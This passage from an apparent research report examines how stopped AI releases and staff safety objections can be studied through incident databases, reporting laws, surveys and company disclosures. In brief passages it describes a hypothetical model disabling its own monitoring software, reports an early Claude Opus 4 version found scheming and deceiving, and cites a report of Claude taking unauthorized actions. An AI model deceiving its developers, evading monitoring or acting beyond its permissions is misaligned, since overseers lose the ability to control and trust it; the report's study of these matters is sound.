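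Incident evidence alone can support several claims about safety culture, meaning how an organisation's people treat danger and those who point it out. Investigators can show that staff recognised a hazard before release, that a particular manager knew of it, and that the company's procedure allowed the launch anyway. One such case refutes a company's claim that its review process catches every serious problem. Investigators can also identify a specific weakness, such as requiring staff to report hazards through someone whose bonus depends on the launch, and recommend a fix. They would need other cases to know how often that weakness leads to harm.

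Incident files leave out averted deployments, so they cannot support conclusions about rates, such as the claim that AI companies ignore most internal warnings or that objecting is futile. They also cannot support ranking companies by the share of their incidents that staff had predicted, because a company whose staff speak up more will tend to score worse.

Claims that a culture has improved need similar care. Suppose that the share of company A's incidents with an overridden warning falls from two thirds to one half. Managers may have started to heed three quarters of objections, up from half. But the share would fall by the same amount if managers had not changed and staff had become more reluctant to speak up, objecting to two thirds of the dangerous plans, down from four fifths. If the company still planned 100 dangerous releases, incidents would drop from 30 to 20 in the first case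 and rise to about 33 in the second. Outsiders who knew only the share could mistake the second case for the first and conclude that the company had become more open to objections.

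## What incident databases capture of stopped systems

Researchers outside a company seldom have its incident files, so most work from public databases, which volunteers, editors and software compile largely from the news. Three of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies). All three accept cases in which no one was injured, so a stopped release could in principle appear in them.

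### Three databases and their definitions

The AIID depends on people who submit reports, usually news articles, and on editors who decide whether each one describes an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts. The database held 1,460 incidents when that paper was written, and its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

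The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) limits near harm to cases where the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system interrupted it. An event is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

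The chief executive in the earlier example cancelled the dosing assistant before any patient had used it. She had no chain of events to interrupt, so her case only loosely resembles that of the worker at the power switch. The guide also presumes that errors confined to testing should be left out. Invented citations in a lawyer's draft, for example, normally become an incident only if the lawyer files the brief. Near misses are a minority of the incidents that the AI Incident Database does accept. In one batch of 100 that it classified, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

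The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a second category, the "issue", for harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". One example is an article on how small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. A leaked story about the assistant's 14 dangerous answers would probably qualify as an issue, but the entry would describe a hazard and might leave out how the company dealt with it. The AIID's standard fields for an incident cover who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, but not who objected before release.

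The OECD's monitor relies on software to find and sort its entries. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the roughly 1,000 daily groups that concern AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. A continuously updated page from OECD (2025) listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards combined by mid-September 2026. These totals count some events more than once, because the software collects articles on an event for only four days and is likely to treat later articles as separate events.

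Under the OECD's definitions, an AI incident requires actual harm, while a hazard is an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Because it covers development, this definition of a hazard is the most inclusive of the definitions. For example, the OECD monitor has labelled a report on the funding and development of AI-enabled weapons a hazard, although the report described no harm. A news story about the dosing assistant could therefore enter the monitor before the assistant's launch. It is less clear whether a story about its cancellation would qualify, since a system that nobody will release can no longer plausibly hurt anyone. The sorting software might still classify the story as a hazard, treat it as an update to an earlier one, or discard it.

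The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and is now open to the public. Anyone can propose an entry. AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy contributed to a controversy, according to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. The repository's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, describes an incident as a sudden crisis or disruption that "becomes public" and "causes or potentially causes harm". Including potential harm helps a stopped system qualify, but the event must also become public, so a cancellation that stays secret cannot be an incident, however dangerous the system was. The same cancellation might qualify if an employee leaked it and a public row followed.

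### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure (attribution), and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it (disclosure), the database must pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition (scope).

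The first filter, read strictly, removes every averted deployment because no harm has occurred. It is more informative to count the dangerous test results as the thing detected. The dosing assistant then passes the first two filters more easily than most real harms do, because its engineers were looking for dangerous answers and knew which system had produced them. A doctor who treats an overdose, by contrast, may never learn that the patient had asked a chatbot.

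Recording is less certain. The spreadsheet of scores will probably survive, but the engineer objected in a chat thread that the company deletes after a year, so a later investigator could easily find the hazard and miss the objection.

Most averted deployments would never be disclosed, for the legal and commercial reasons already described. The few that are disclosed may still go unrecorded, because a story about a product that never appeared may run as business news. The AIID's contributors, who mostly send in incident articles they happen to read, might not think to submit it. The AIID's scope then excludes most of the rest, at least from its list of incidents.

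The table follows 1,000 harms caused by released systems and 1,000 averted deployments through the filters. The losses multiply because each pass rate applies only to the cases that got through the filter above it. All the pass rates are invented.

| Filter | Harms from released systems: pass rate | Remaining | Averted deployments: pass rate | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 800 | 100% | 1,000 |
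| Attribution | 50% | 400 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Recording | 80% | 320 | 60% | 600 |
| Disclosure | 40% | 128 | 2% | 12 |
| Capture | 50% | 64 | 25% | 3 |
| Scope | 90% | 58 | 10% | 0.3 |

On these figures, a harm is almost 200 times as likely as an averted deployment to end up in the database. No single change would close this gap. If ten times as many averted deployments became public, the database would hold about three entries for every 1,000 of them. If editors instead accepted every report they received, and disclosure stayed the same, the result would also be three. Both changes together would produce 30, about half the figure for harms.

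The stopped systems that reach a database will tend to come from prominent organisations. A leak from a famous AI company is more likely to make the news, be noticed by a contributor and start the kind of controversy that AIAAIC looks for. A hospital supplier with 300 employees could cancel a dozen dangerous products without any of them being recorded.

The pass rates for released systems may also be large overestimates. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025, AI chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with people in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to rival chatbots. They found 77 matching entries in the OECD monitor for the same year, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. Most of the 4 million conversations presumably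 led to no injury that a newspaper would report. Still, if the databases miss this much of what released products do, the absence of entries about unreleased ones provides almost no information.

### What companies must report to governments

Some laws require companies to report AI incidents to the authorities, and these reports could in principle cover events that journalists never hear about. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions of an incident that trigger these duties, and nearly all of them require harm.

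The EU AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", which it defines as one where an AI system directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest. Near misses do not count, so the dosing assistant's fourteen dangerous answers to simulated patients are not a serious incident. The company would have had to file a report if the assistant had gone on sale in Europe as a high-risk system and a patient had died.

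Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 involve actual harm: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same list. An earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

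The fourth kind covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It doesn't require an injury, and the model need not have been released. Suppose that engineers use an unreleased model to write code, discover that it has been disabling the software that monitors it, and persuade the company to cancel the launch. If the added risk were grave enough, the company would have to tell the state about the deception, but not about the planned launch, the engineers' objection or the cancellation.

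This clause exempts behaviour that appears during an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer that finds deception in such a test before release and drops the model does not have to report it. The exemption is sensible, since companies would otherwise have a reason not to run these tests. But it also excludes the discoveries that a careful safety team is most likely to make before a launch.

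Even the reports that companies file may not reach researchers. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state law requires public disclosure of incident reports, and that reports under the EU Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

### Why public campaigns find systems already in use

Campaigners and journalists sometimes get algorithms stopped when no law requires it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics had tried to stop, including chatbots, policing tools and programs that allocate welfare benefits. The researchers read every incident posted before 2024 in the AIID, AIAAIC and a Latin American collection called Not My AI, and added cases from research articles, experts and web searches. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 in at least one place, mostly after deployment.

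Johnson and colleagues divide the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or never happen. In *discovery*, the public learns that a system exists or that it may do harm. In *diagnosis*, critics gather evidence, for instance by testing the system or requesting official records. In *dissemination*, they spread their concerns through the press, social media or protests. *Dialogue* is the exchange with the system's owner, who may deny the problem at first. The owner or a public authority then makes a *decision* to repair, keep or abandon the system. *Death* covers what happens after abandonment, including compensation and the sale of the same technology under another name.

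A chatbot called Tessa went through most of these phases within days. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, had offered it since February 2022 to people with concerns about eating and body image. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice, such as counting calories, that could trigger an eating disorder. One of the charity's vice-presidents accused the activist of lying, the post spread, and two days later the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down.

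The activist could do this because she could use the chatbot. To diagnose a problem, outsiders normally need a system's outputs or people it has affected, and an unreleased product offers neither. Johnson and colleagues also found that many owners did not disclose a system publicly until it was in operation. Pittsburgh had tried out predictive policing for more than a year before a published report revealed it. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them, which suggests that stopping a system depends heavily on somebody noticing it.

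A successful internal objection can skip the public phases. The engineer discovers the danger, the review team diagnoses it, and the chief executive decides, all without dissemination. Johnson and colleagues found that complaints settled in private were less likely to end with the problem resolved or the system abandoned, but they studied complaints from outsiders that had left a public trace. Their finding is weak evidence of what happens when an employee complains to her manager.

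The choice of cases adds to the bias towards systems in use. Johnson and colleagues needed enough public material to construct a timeline, so they favoured the best-documented cases in each field. That was reasonable for a study of how campaigns unfold, but the figure of 24 out of 40 cannot be used to estimate how often organisations give up harmful systems. The study also doesn't establish why they do so, because relatively few owners gave reasons. Those reasons often mentioned harm, but Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholder pressure and financial projections also played a part.

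### The few systems stopped before use

A few of the 40 cases did end before the system went into use, and the way each became known is revealing.

Missouri published its plan for an algorithm, NF LOC, that would decide who qualified for home care, and released the algorithm itself for public comment. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and found that many people would lose care. The state dropped the plan. This is the best-documented averted deployment in the set, because the public could examine the system while it was still a proposal. The known objections came from outside the state government, so the case is weak evidence about whether officials listen to their own staff.

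Other proposals became public because they would have affected people directly. Residents of a Brooklyn apartment complex fought their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrance and protested outside. In São Paulo, a public defender and several civil society groups went to court over a facial recognition system proposed for the metro, and a judge ruled that it did not comply with Brazil's data protection law. In both cases, opponents had learned of the plan in time to resist it.

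A New Zealand case comes closer to an internal objection because the concern arose within the process for approving the work. Officials had proposed a model to predict which children were at risk, and a request for ethics approval of further research raised major concerns. The Social Development Minister, who was responsible for the policy, then halted the deployment. For this case, Johnson and colleagues drew on a later published account of child protection in the country. The project was also a government one, and governments leave papers and answer questions in ways that private companies do not.

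Amazon's recruiting software is the only well-known corporate example in the set. The software screened résumés and was biased against women, so the company disbanded the internal team that had built it. Reuters revealed the project in 2018, citing unnamed people familiar with it. Accounts differ on whether Amazon's recruiters ever used the tool's recommendations, so it may have been used before it was stopped. The development team's discovery of bias also does not show that anyone objected to a release.

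These cases came to light through a public consultation, local opposition, a lawsuit, an official approval process and a leak. The first four routes depend on the organisation having to tell somebody about its plan. A private company usually has no such obligation for an unannounced product, so of these routes only a leak could reveal it.

### What the databases are good for

Atherton and McGregor describe the AIID as strongest as a map of documented events, public claims and institutional responses, and weakest as a statistical census. They also warn that a lack of records does not show that a sector or country has had no incidents. Deployments may likewise have been averted without appearing in the database.

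The databases can still help someone who has learned of a stopped system in another way. If a former employee described the dosing assistant to a researcher, the researcher could search for incidents involving rival products that advised patients on medication. Several reports of patients taking dangerous doses would support the engineer's objection, especially if the rival products worked in a similar way. Finding no reports would be much weaker evidence against the objection, because harms might have occurred without passing the filters. The researcher would also have to check how many people used the rival products, since two incidents among 500 patients suggest a much higher rate of harm than two among 5 million.

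Entries on released systems also help trace withdrawals. The AIID records responses to incidents, such as a company suspending a product, disabling a feature or changing its review process. These records show which harms prompted an organisation to act publicly. They can also lead to documents, such as court filings, that mention earlier versions or plans.

Incident databases rarely show whether staff had warned about a release. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that current databases depend on voluntary, mostly public information, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an AI agent's written reasoning. Internal emails and review minutes, where any objections might be recorded, are at least as sensitive. Researchers therefore cannot determine even the share of incidents in which a warning was overridden.

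Some proposed changes would help more than collecting more news stories. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a US government workshop, suggests a channel where engineers could report failures anonymously. It also suggests a database that lists AI systems before any incident occurs, so that researchers could follow each system over its life. The anonymous channel would address disclosure, but it would still need a category for cancelled products. The database could help supply the missing count of planned releases. If the dosing assistant had been listed from the design stage, researchers could see that it never launched and would know which company to ask.

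## Surveys and interviews with people who build AI

People who worked on a cancelled AI system know that it existed, even if no newspaper mentioned it. Researchers who ask them directly can avoid most of the filters that keep stopped systems out of incident databases. Chappidi and Singh looked for abandoned systems in a public database, then asked practitioners about their own, and got very different impressions from the two sources of why organisations give up on AI.

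### Two samples of abandoned systems

The database was the AIAAIC Repository, which relies on publicly available reports and held 2,109 entries in October 2025. One field describes how the organisation responded. Chappidi and Singh searched it for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal" and found 143 entries. They excluded 52 because the case did not involve an AI system, or the organisation had only modified the system or later brought it back. The remaining 91 abandoned systems make up about 4% of the repository. Organisations had abandoned 77 of them (85%) after deployment, so at most 14 could be averted deployments.

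Chappidi and Singh ran an anonymous online survey, recruiting through open calls on LinkedIn, Slack and mailing lists and at workshops. Thirty-six people completed it, and the researchers excluded eight who had not worked on designing, developing or deploying AI. The remaining 28 described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, 5 that they thought their organisations should have stopped but had not, and 23 that they considered justified. For the first two groups, respondents ticked the factors that had counted, or should have counted, against the system.

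| Reason | Database (91) | Survey: abandoned (12) | Survey: continued (5) | Survey: both (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 | 0 | 3 (18%) |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 or 45 (53% or 49%) | 6 | 2 | 8 (47%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 or 37 (42% or 41%) | 1 | 0 | 1 (6%) |
| Development difficulties | 26 or 23 (29% or 25%) | 11 | 3 | 14 (82%) |
| Resource constraints | 4 (4%) | 6 | 3 | 9 (53%) |
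| Organisational dynamics | 3 or 10 (3% or 11%) | 8 | 1 | 9 (53%) |

A system can have several reasons for being abandoned. "Development difficulties" include unusable data and poor performance, and "organisational dynamics" include changing priorities and weak support from leaders. Where the table gives two database counts, the first comes from the paper's text and the second from its summary table. The paper does not explain the differences, which are small except for organisational dynamics. Its appendix also gives different reasons for one of the 12 abandoned systems. These discrepancies do not affect the figures for ethical concerns.

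Those figures are 89% in the database and 18% in the survey. The survey figure includes systems that did not stop, so the fairer comparison with the database is the 25% share among the 12 systems that organisations abandoned.

The difference in sampling could produce all of the remaining gap. Suppose that a quarter of all abandoned systems involve an ethical concern. The database would still show 89% if it recorded 12% of those systems and only 0.5% of the rest. For that to happen, an abandoned system would have to be about 24 times as likely to enter the database when someone had raised an ethical concern. That ratio is large but believable, because AIAAIC collects controversies, and a company rarely causes one by dropping a system that costs too much.

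Chance is a less likely explanation. With only 12 cases, the true share could lie anywhere from about 5% to 57% even if the sample were random, but 57% is still far below 89%. The sample was not random, because people who saw the open calls chose whether to answer and which systems to describe.

Some of the gap may also be real. Eleven of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey stopped before deployment, while most of those in the database had already reached the public. A released system can hurt people, and their complaints may raise ethical concerns that nobody had at the design stage. Knowing why the 14 database systems that ended before release were abandoned would help separate this effect from sampling bias.

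The reasons also come from people who know different things about the decision. For the database, the lead researcher inferred the reasons from the entries and linked press coverage, and journalists hear from critics more often than they see a project's budget. Survey respondents know about their own team's deadlines and staffing, but may not know that a reviewer raised an ethical concern with the head of product.

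### Three ethical concerns and one ignored warning

All three survey cases that cite ethics also involved other factors, which makes an internal objection hard to find even in insiders' answers. One was a chatbot for people applying to public assistance programmes. Its respondent ticked misinformation and overreliance, but also low use in a pilot, changed priorities and a long timeline. Another was a system meant to identify fishing operations with a high risk of labour abuse. The concerns were discrimination, privacy and loss of human control, but the team also had no reliable way to measure what it wanted to predict. The third was a tool for software engineers, and its respondent ticked general concerns about AI along with factors in all five other categories.

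Only the fishing system and the engineers' tool stopped before deployment. In both cases the respondent also reported stakeholder feedback against building the system, but Chappidi and Singh use "stakeholder" for employees, users and outside experts. The published answers therefore don't establish that an employee objected, or that such an objection stopped the project.

One of the five continued systems extracted details from property leases. The respondent had given a clearer warning in this case, about hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), but the client preferred to try an AI solution first.

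In this survey, 12 of the 17 systems stopped (71%), but that figure is not the rate at which objections were heeded. The 12 may have stopped without anyone objecting, and the respondents who disapproved of the other five may not have told anyone. Some of the cases were probably not planned releases, since eight respondents worked in academia and one abandoned project failed partly because its method would not have interested other researchers.

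Most respondents also reported having no set process for deciding whether to build or abandon a system. If that is typical, a subpoena for minutes of these decisions would often produce none.

### How often companies stop AI projects

A much larger survey shows that companies routinely abandon AI projects. S&P Global (2025) asked 1,006 midlevel and senior professionals in North America and Europe about their organisations' use of AI. It found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. On average, organisations reported scrapping 46% of projects between proof of concept (a small trial of whether an idea works) and broad adoption. Many of these were probably tools for a company's own staff, so a scrapped project is not always an averted deployment.

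The explanations people give mostly concern business. In the same survey, organisations used cost more often than any other factor to choose between projects. In *'AI fatigue' is settling in as companies' proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025), the consultant Erik Brown blamed many failures on companies that picked the wrong use for AI or the wrong kind of AI for the job. This fits Chappidi and Singh's survey, where respondents reported development difficulties in 11 of the 12 abandoned systems and ethical concerns in three.

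However, neither survey can show how often safety was the real reason for ending a project. S&P Global reports that 38% of organisations named data privacy as a challenge, 38% security risks and 37% cost, but these are difficulties with generative AI in general, not reasons for ending a project. Companies with high failure rates were also more likely to report resistance from customers and employees, but this could mean that staff ignored a clumsy tool or that engineers thought it was dangerous.

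Companies drop AI projects so often that a product's disappearance is weak evidence that anyone objected to it. Suppose a company runs 100 trial projects and drops 46, two of them because of safety objections. An outsider who assumed that each dropped project had ended over safety would be wrong about 44 of the 46.

### What became of individual objections

Interviews cover fewer people than surveys but can record what each person said and what happened next. Most of the detailed accounts predate 2025 and describe companies as they were several years ago. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They collected 115 survey responses in 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents, not all of whom worked on AI.

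The outcomes varied widely. When one engineer reported a fault in software that simulated construction cranes, the company investigated at once and found a data entry error. Another proposed that an app track employees only while they were on site. His manager shared his worry about privacy but said the change was too much work. On another project, the engineer who had reported the crane fault objected that rounding off map coordinates would wrongly deny some people insurance. The client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

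Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve when they challenged an organisation's established goals. A company can fix a bug and keep its product, but to satisfy an engineer who thinks the product should not exist, it would have to give the product up. Objections that would avert a deployment are usually of this second kind. The closest example in the study came from an engineer working on hospital software, who told his manager to fire him because he would not risk patients' lives on a rushed update. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

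Some engineers got their way by means other than an ethical argument. A researcher who feared that facial identification would enable surveillance told his managers that the team was too short-staffed to build it, and they agreed to a narrower project. The contract engineer who had wanted to limit the tracking app resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project he had worked on. He thought his departure had made the consulting firm look incapable of managing the work. Another engineer deliberately did a poor job on software for getting past spam filters.

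In the first two cases, a colleague filling in a survey might honestly tick "resource constraints". Respondents to Chappidi and Singh's survey gave that reason for six abandoned systems. Some of those answers could also leave out an objection, though nothing in them shows that any do.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found the same habit among people whose job was to raise concerns. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. One, whom they call Kate, said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. If a team then delays a launch, its files may describe a quality problem from the first meeting onwards. The person who objects can therefore be the first to present the delay as a product choice, well before any press release,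 and even a researcher with every internal document could miss the objection.

Kate's approach makes sense given what the others told Ali and colleagues. Product teams were friendly but put launches first, and they often consulted ethics staff only after training a model and setting a launch date. One former ethics worker said no vice-president wanted to support a team that got in the way of a launch. Several interviewees nevertheless described problems where the right answer was to leave AI out of the feature entirely.

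Ali and colleagues also cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. This figure counts auditors, so it is compatible with almost any share of recommendations being implemented. An auditor who made 50 recommendations and saw 49 adopted would still be among the 80%. The figure also covers recommendations of every kind, and few of them may have asked for a release to stop.

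Chappidi and Singh summarise two other studies that help explain why concerns do not reach senior staff. Rakova and colleagues (2021) found that the incentives of individuals and teams often conflicted with their company's stated mission. Kawakami and colleagues (2024) used interviews and design exercises to study decisions about AI in US public agencies, and found a disconnect between the concerns of frontline workers and the views of staff with more power.

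### Whether the newer evidence is different

The broadest recent evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) of 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. It reports that since about 2023 more companies have put in place dedicated staff, oversight boards, set procedures for fairness testing, and risk thresholds that a tool must meet before deployment. It also reports that some employees' performance is now judged partly on documentation. If this continues, future objections should leave more records inside companies than older ones did.

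Responsible AI work still conflicts with launch dates. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development, and many report pushback from leaders when it would cost money or delay a launch. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of professionals' experience of AI bias, participants described exhaustion after managers and colleagues repeatedly set aside their concerns about fairness or called them impractical.

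The 120 studies show how widespread the complaint is, but they don't measure how often companies reject objections. A study can be among the 120 because a few of its interviewees were frustrated, and a company that heeded half of its staff's objections would still have plenty of frustrated staff. According to Deng and colleagues, 106 of the studies relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. That leaves very little evidence about developers in China, who now produce many of the leading open models.

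### What anonymity can and cannot fix

Nearly all of these researchers promise participants anonymity. This protects employees who might lose their jobs if they described a dangerous product under their own names. It also lets people describe cases that embarrass them. Even so, four of the 25 people who spoke to Ali and colleagues refused to be recorded.

An employee who describes an unreleased product anonymously is less likely to get caught, but she still breaks any confidentiality agreement that covers it. A detailed description may also identify her, because perhaps only a dozen people knew about the product. The employees with the best evidence of an averted deployment therefore have the strongest reasons to say nothing. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company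 lawyers.

Memory is another source of error. Widder and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one saw it coming. An engineer who felt vaguely uneasy about a system that later hurt someone may remember giving a firm warning. An engineer who objected to a system that the company then quietly dropped may forget having objected. Both errors would make companies look worse at listening than they are. A manager's memory could easily make them look better.

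People also want to appear decent, even to an interviewer who will not name them. Engineers may exaggerate how forcefully they objected, and managers may exaggerate how readily they listened. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that ethical issues rarely surfaced there because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in the algorithms of his part of the company. Ali and colleagues withheld the company's name to protect him, so readers cannot check his account against the public record. When a former executive gives an interview to the press, former colleagues can at least challenge the account.

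The hardest people to reach are those who never object. Widder and colleagues recruited engineers who already had ethical concerns, and they say their results therefore cannot show how common any concern is. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study conducted inside one organisation, describes the people such a sample misses. Staff outside the governance team largely ignored the forms for assessing risk. Asked by the researchers about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied that the project had none.

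A larger survey suggests that developers who stay silent sometimes do have misgivings. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), scholars in Oslo analysed a 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. Some of them might object before building it, so the remaining 26% is not an estimate of how many would object. But if nobody objects to many dangerous releases, a company could heed every objection it receives and still release most of its dangerous systems.

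### A question that would estimate the heeding rate

A better survey would have every respondent describe what happened with a release chosen by a fixed rule, so that people could not pick their most memorable dispute. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), an interview study of product managers, included a question about how comfortable people feel raising fairness or safety concerns with colleagues. That is a reasonable way to learn about a team's mood, but people can feel comfortable raising concerns that their managers always ignore.

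For a survey at the end of 2026, the questions might run as follows:

> Think of the last AI system or major feature you worked on that had a planned release date in 2025. (1) Before that date, did anyone in your organisation tell someone with power over the release that it should not go ahead for safety or ethical reasons? (2) What had happened by 1 December 2026? (Released without changes to address the objection; released with such changes; not released; don't know.) (3) If it was not released, do you think it would have been released without the objection? What makes you think so?

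The planned date excludes ideas nobody meant to launch. The gap of at least 11 months gives short delays time to end, and the separate answer for changed releases keeps a release with an added safeguard from counting as a cancellation. The third question matters because a company may drop a product because of its cost a week after someone objects to its risks. Answers from respondents who saw the decision in writing would deserve more weight than guesses.

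Suppose 2,000 people answer and 200 of them each report an objection to a system. Of those 200 systems, 90 were released without relevant changes, 70 were released with them, and 30 were never released. The other 10 respondents don't know what happened. Excluding those 10, 30 of 190 objections, or 16%, were followed by a stopped release. If respondents believe that 12 of the 30 releases would have stopped anyway, the estimated share of objections that were heeded falls to 18 of 190, or 9%. Counting the 70 changed releases as well would raise it to 88 of 190, or 46%, so a newspaper could report very different numbers from the same answers. At the same rate of objections, researchers with only 28 respondents, as in Chappidi and Singh's survey, could expect to hear of about three.

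The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording. Researchers should draw names at random from staff lists, include people who have since left, and describe the survey as one about product launches, because an invitation to discuss ethics would attract people with grievances. They should also ask how many people worked on each release, because a project with 50 staff is ten times as likely to be reported as one with five. They can correct for this by giving answers about larger teams less weight.

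Researchers could protect respondents further with randomised response. Each person secretly rolls a die before a yes-or-no question, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six whatever the truth, and answers honestly on any other roll. Nobody can then be certain that a given "yes" is true. If *p* is the true share of "yes" and everyone follows the rules, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/6 + (2/3)*p*, so researchers can solve for *p*. If 25% say yes when asked whether anyone objected, the true share is about 12.5%. If 18% say yes when asked whether an objection stopped the release, the true share is about 2%, which implies a heeding rate of 16%.

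The protection greatly reduces precision. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on that 2% is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the heeding rate could be anything from zero to more than a third. Direct questions would give a far narrower range if people with something to hide were willing to answer them.

Researchers should also ask whether respondents had a serious concern about the release that they never raised with anyone. The answers would give some idea of how many potential objections never reach a manager. They would not give the objection rate, because that depends on which planned releases were dangerous, and staff who never noticed a danger cannot report it.

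## What developers say when they hold a system back

When a developer holds a system back, it usually says nothing, explains the decision as a product choice, or announces restraint by presenting the stop as a safety decision. The chief executive who cancelled the dosing assistant could have done any of these, so which one a developer chooses is a poor guide to whether anyone objected.

### Silence until something ships

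Outsiders can document a developer's silence about a withheld system only after that silence ends. In March 2023, Anthropic disclosed in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it wanted to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities and had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. It does not seem to have announced the decision in 2022, and its explanation appeared in the same month as Claude's public launch.

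Anthropic was also slow to disclose some pauses in training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company revealed in September 2026 that it had slowed parts of its model development and testing after a series of incidents. It had used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which it runs models. OpenAI had given details of a two-week training pause in August, after the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to a newsletter by Kahn (2026). Neither company was reported to have cancelled a release. Both disclosures followed incidents, which gave the companies something to explain. A company has less reason to mention a pause when an engineer's objection stops work before anything goes wrong.

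Developers may also describe earlier, unreleased versions of a model in the system card they publish at launch. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, prints an early version's answers to harmful requests beside the launched version's answers. The comparison shows what further training changed, but not whether anyone had wanted to launch the early version.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 comes closer to recording an internal objection. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested an early version for Anthropic, found that the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version, either inside or outside the company. Anthropic published this advice and reported that it had largely fixed the underlying problem in later versions. Apollo was acting as a reviewer, so its advice arguably counts as an internal objection. But developers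 routinely replace early versions as training continues, and Anthropic may never have planned to release this one. Its own staff had also noticed similar behaviour and might have fixed it without Apollo's advice.

Anthropic had an obvious reason to publish the advice only with the finished model. If it had done so earlier, customers and rivals would have learned that its next model was deceptive before the company had a fix. After the launch, the same disclosure made its testing look effective. If Anthropic had abandoned the model instead, it would have had no system card in which to mention the advice.

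System cards therefore tend to describe objections that a developer could resolve by fixing the model. The engineer in the dosing example opposed launching the system in any form, so the company would have had no later version in which to show that it had listened to her. A reader who relied on system cards could easily conclude that safety testing delays models but never leads developers to cancel them.

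### Product reasons, and the sentence about Alpaca

Anthropic gave a product-choice explanation in the case of Claude 3.5 Opus. The company had said it would release the model in 2024, but by November it had not done so and had removed wording about the model from its website. According to a Bloomberg passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, a spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision to show only models that were available and benchmarked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still planned to release the model but repeatedly declined to give a timetable. The next Opus model the company released was Claude Opus 4.

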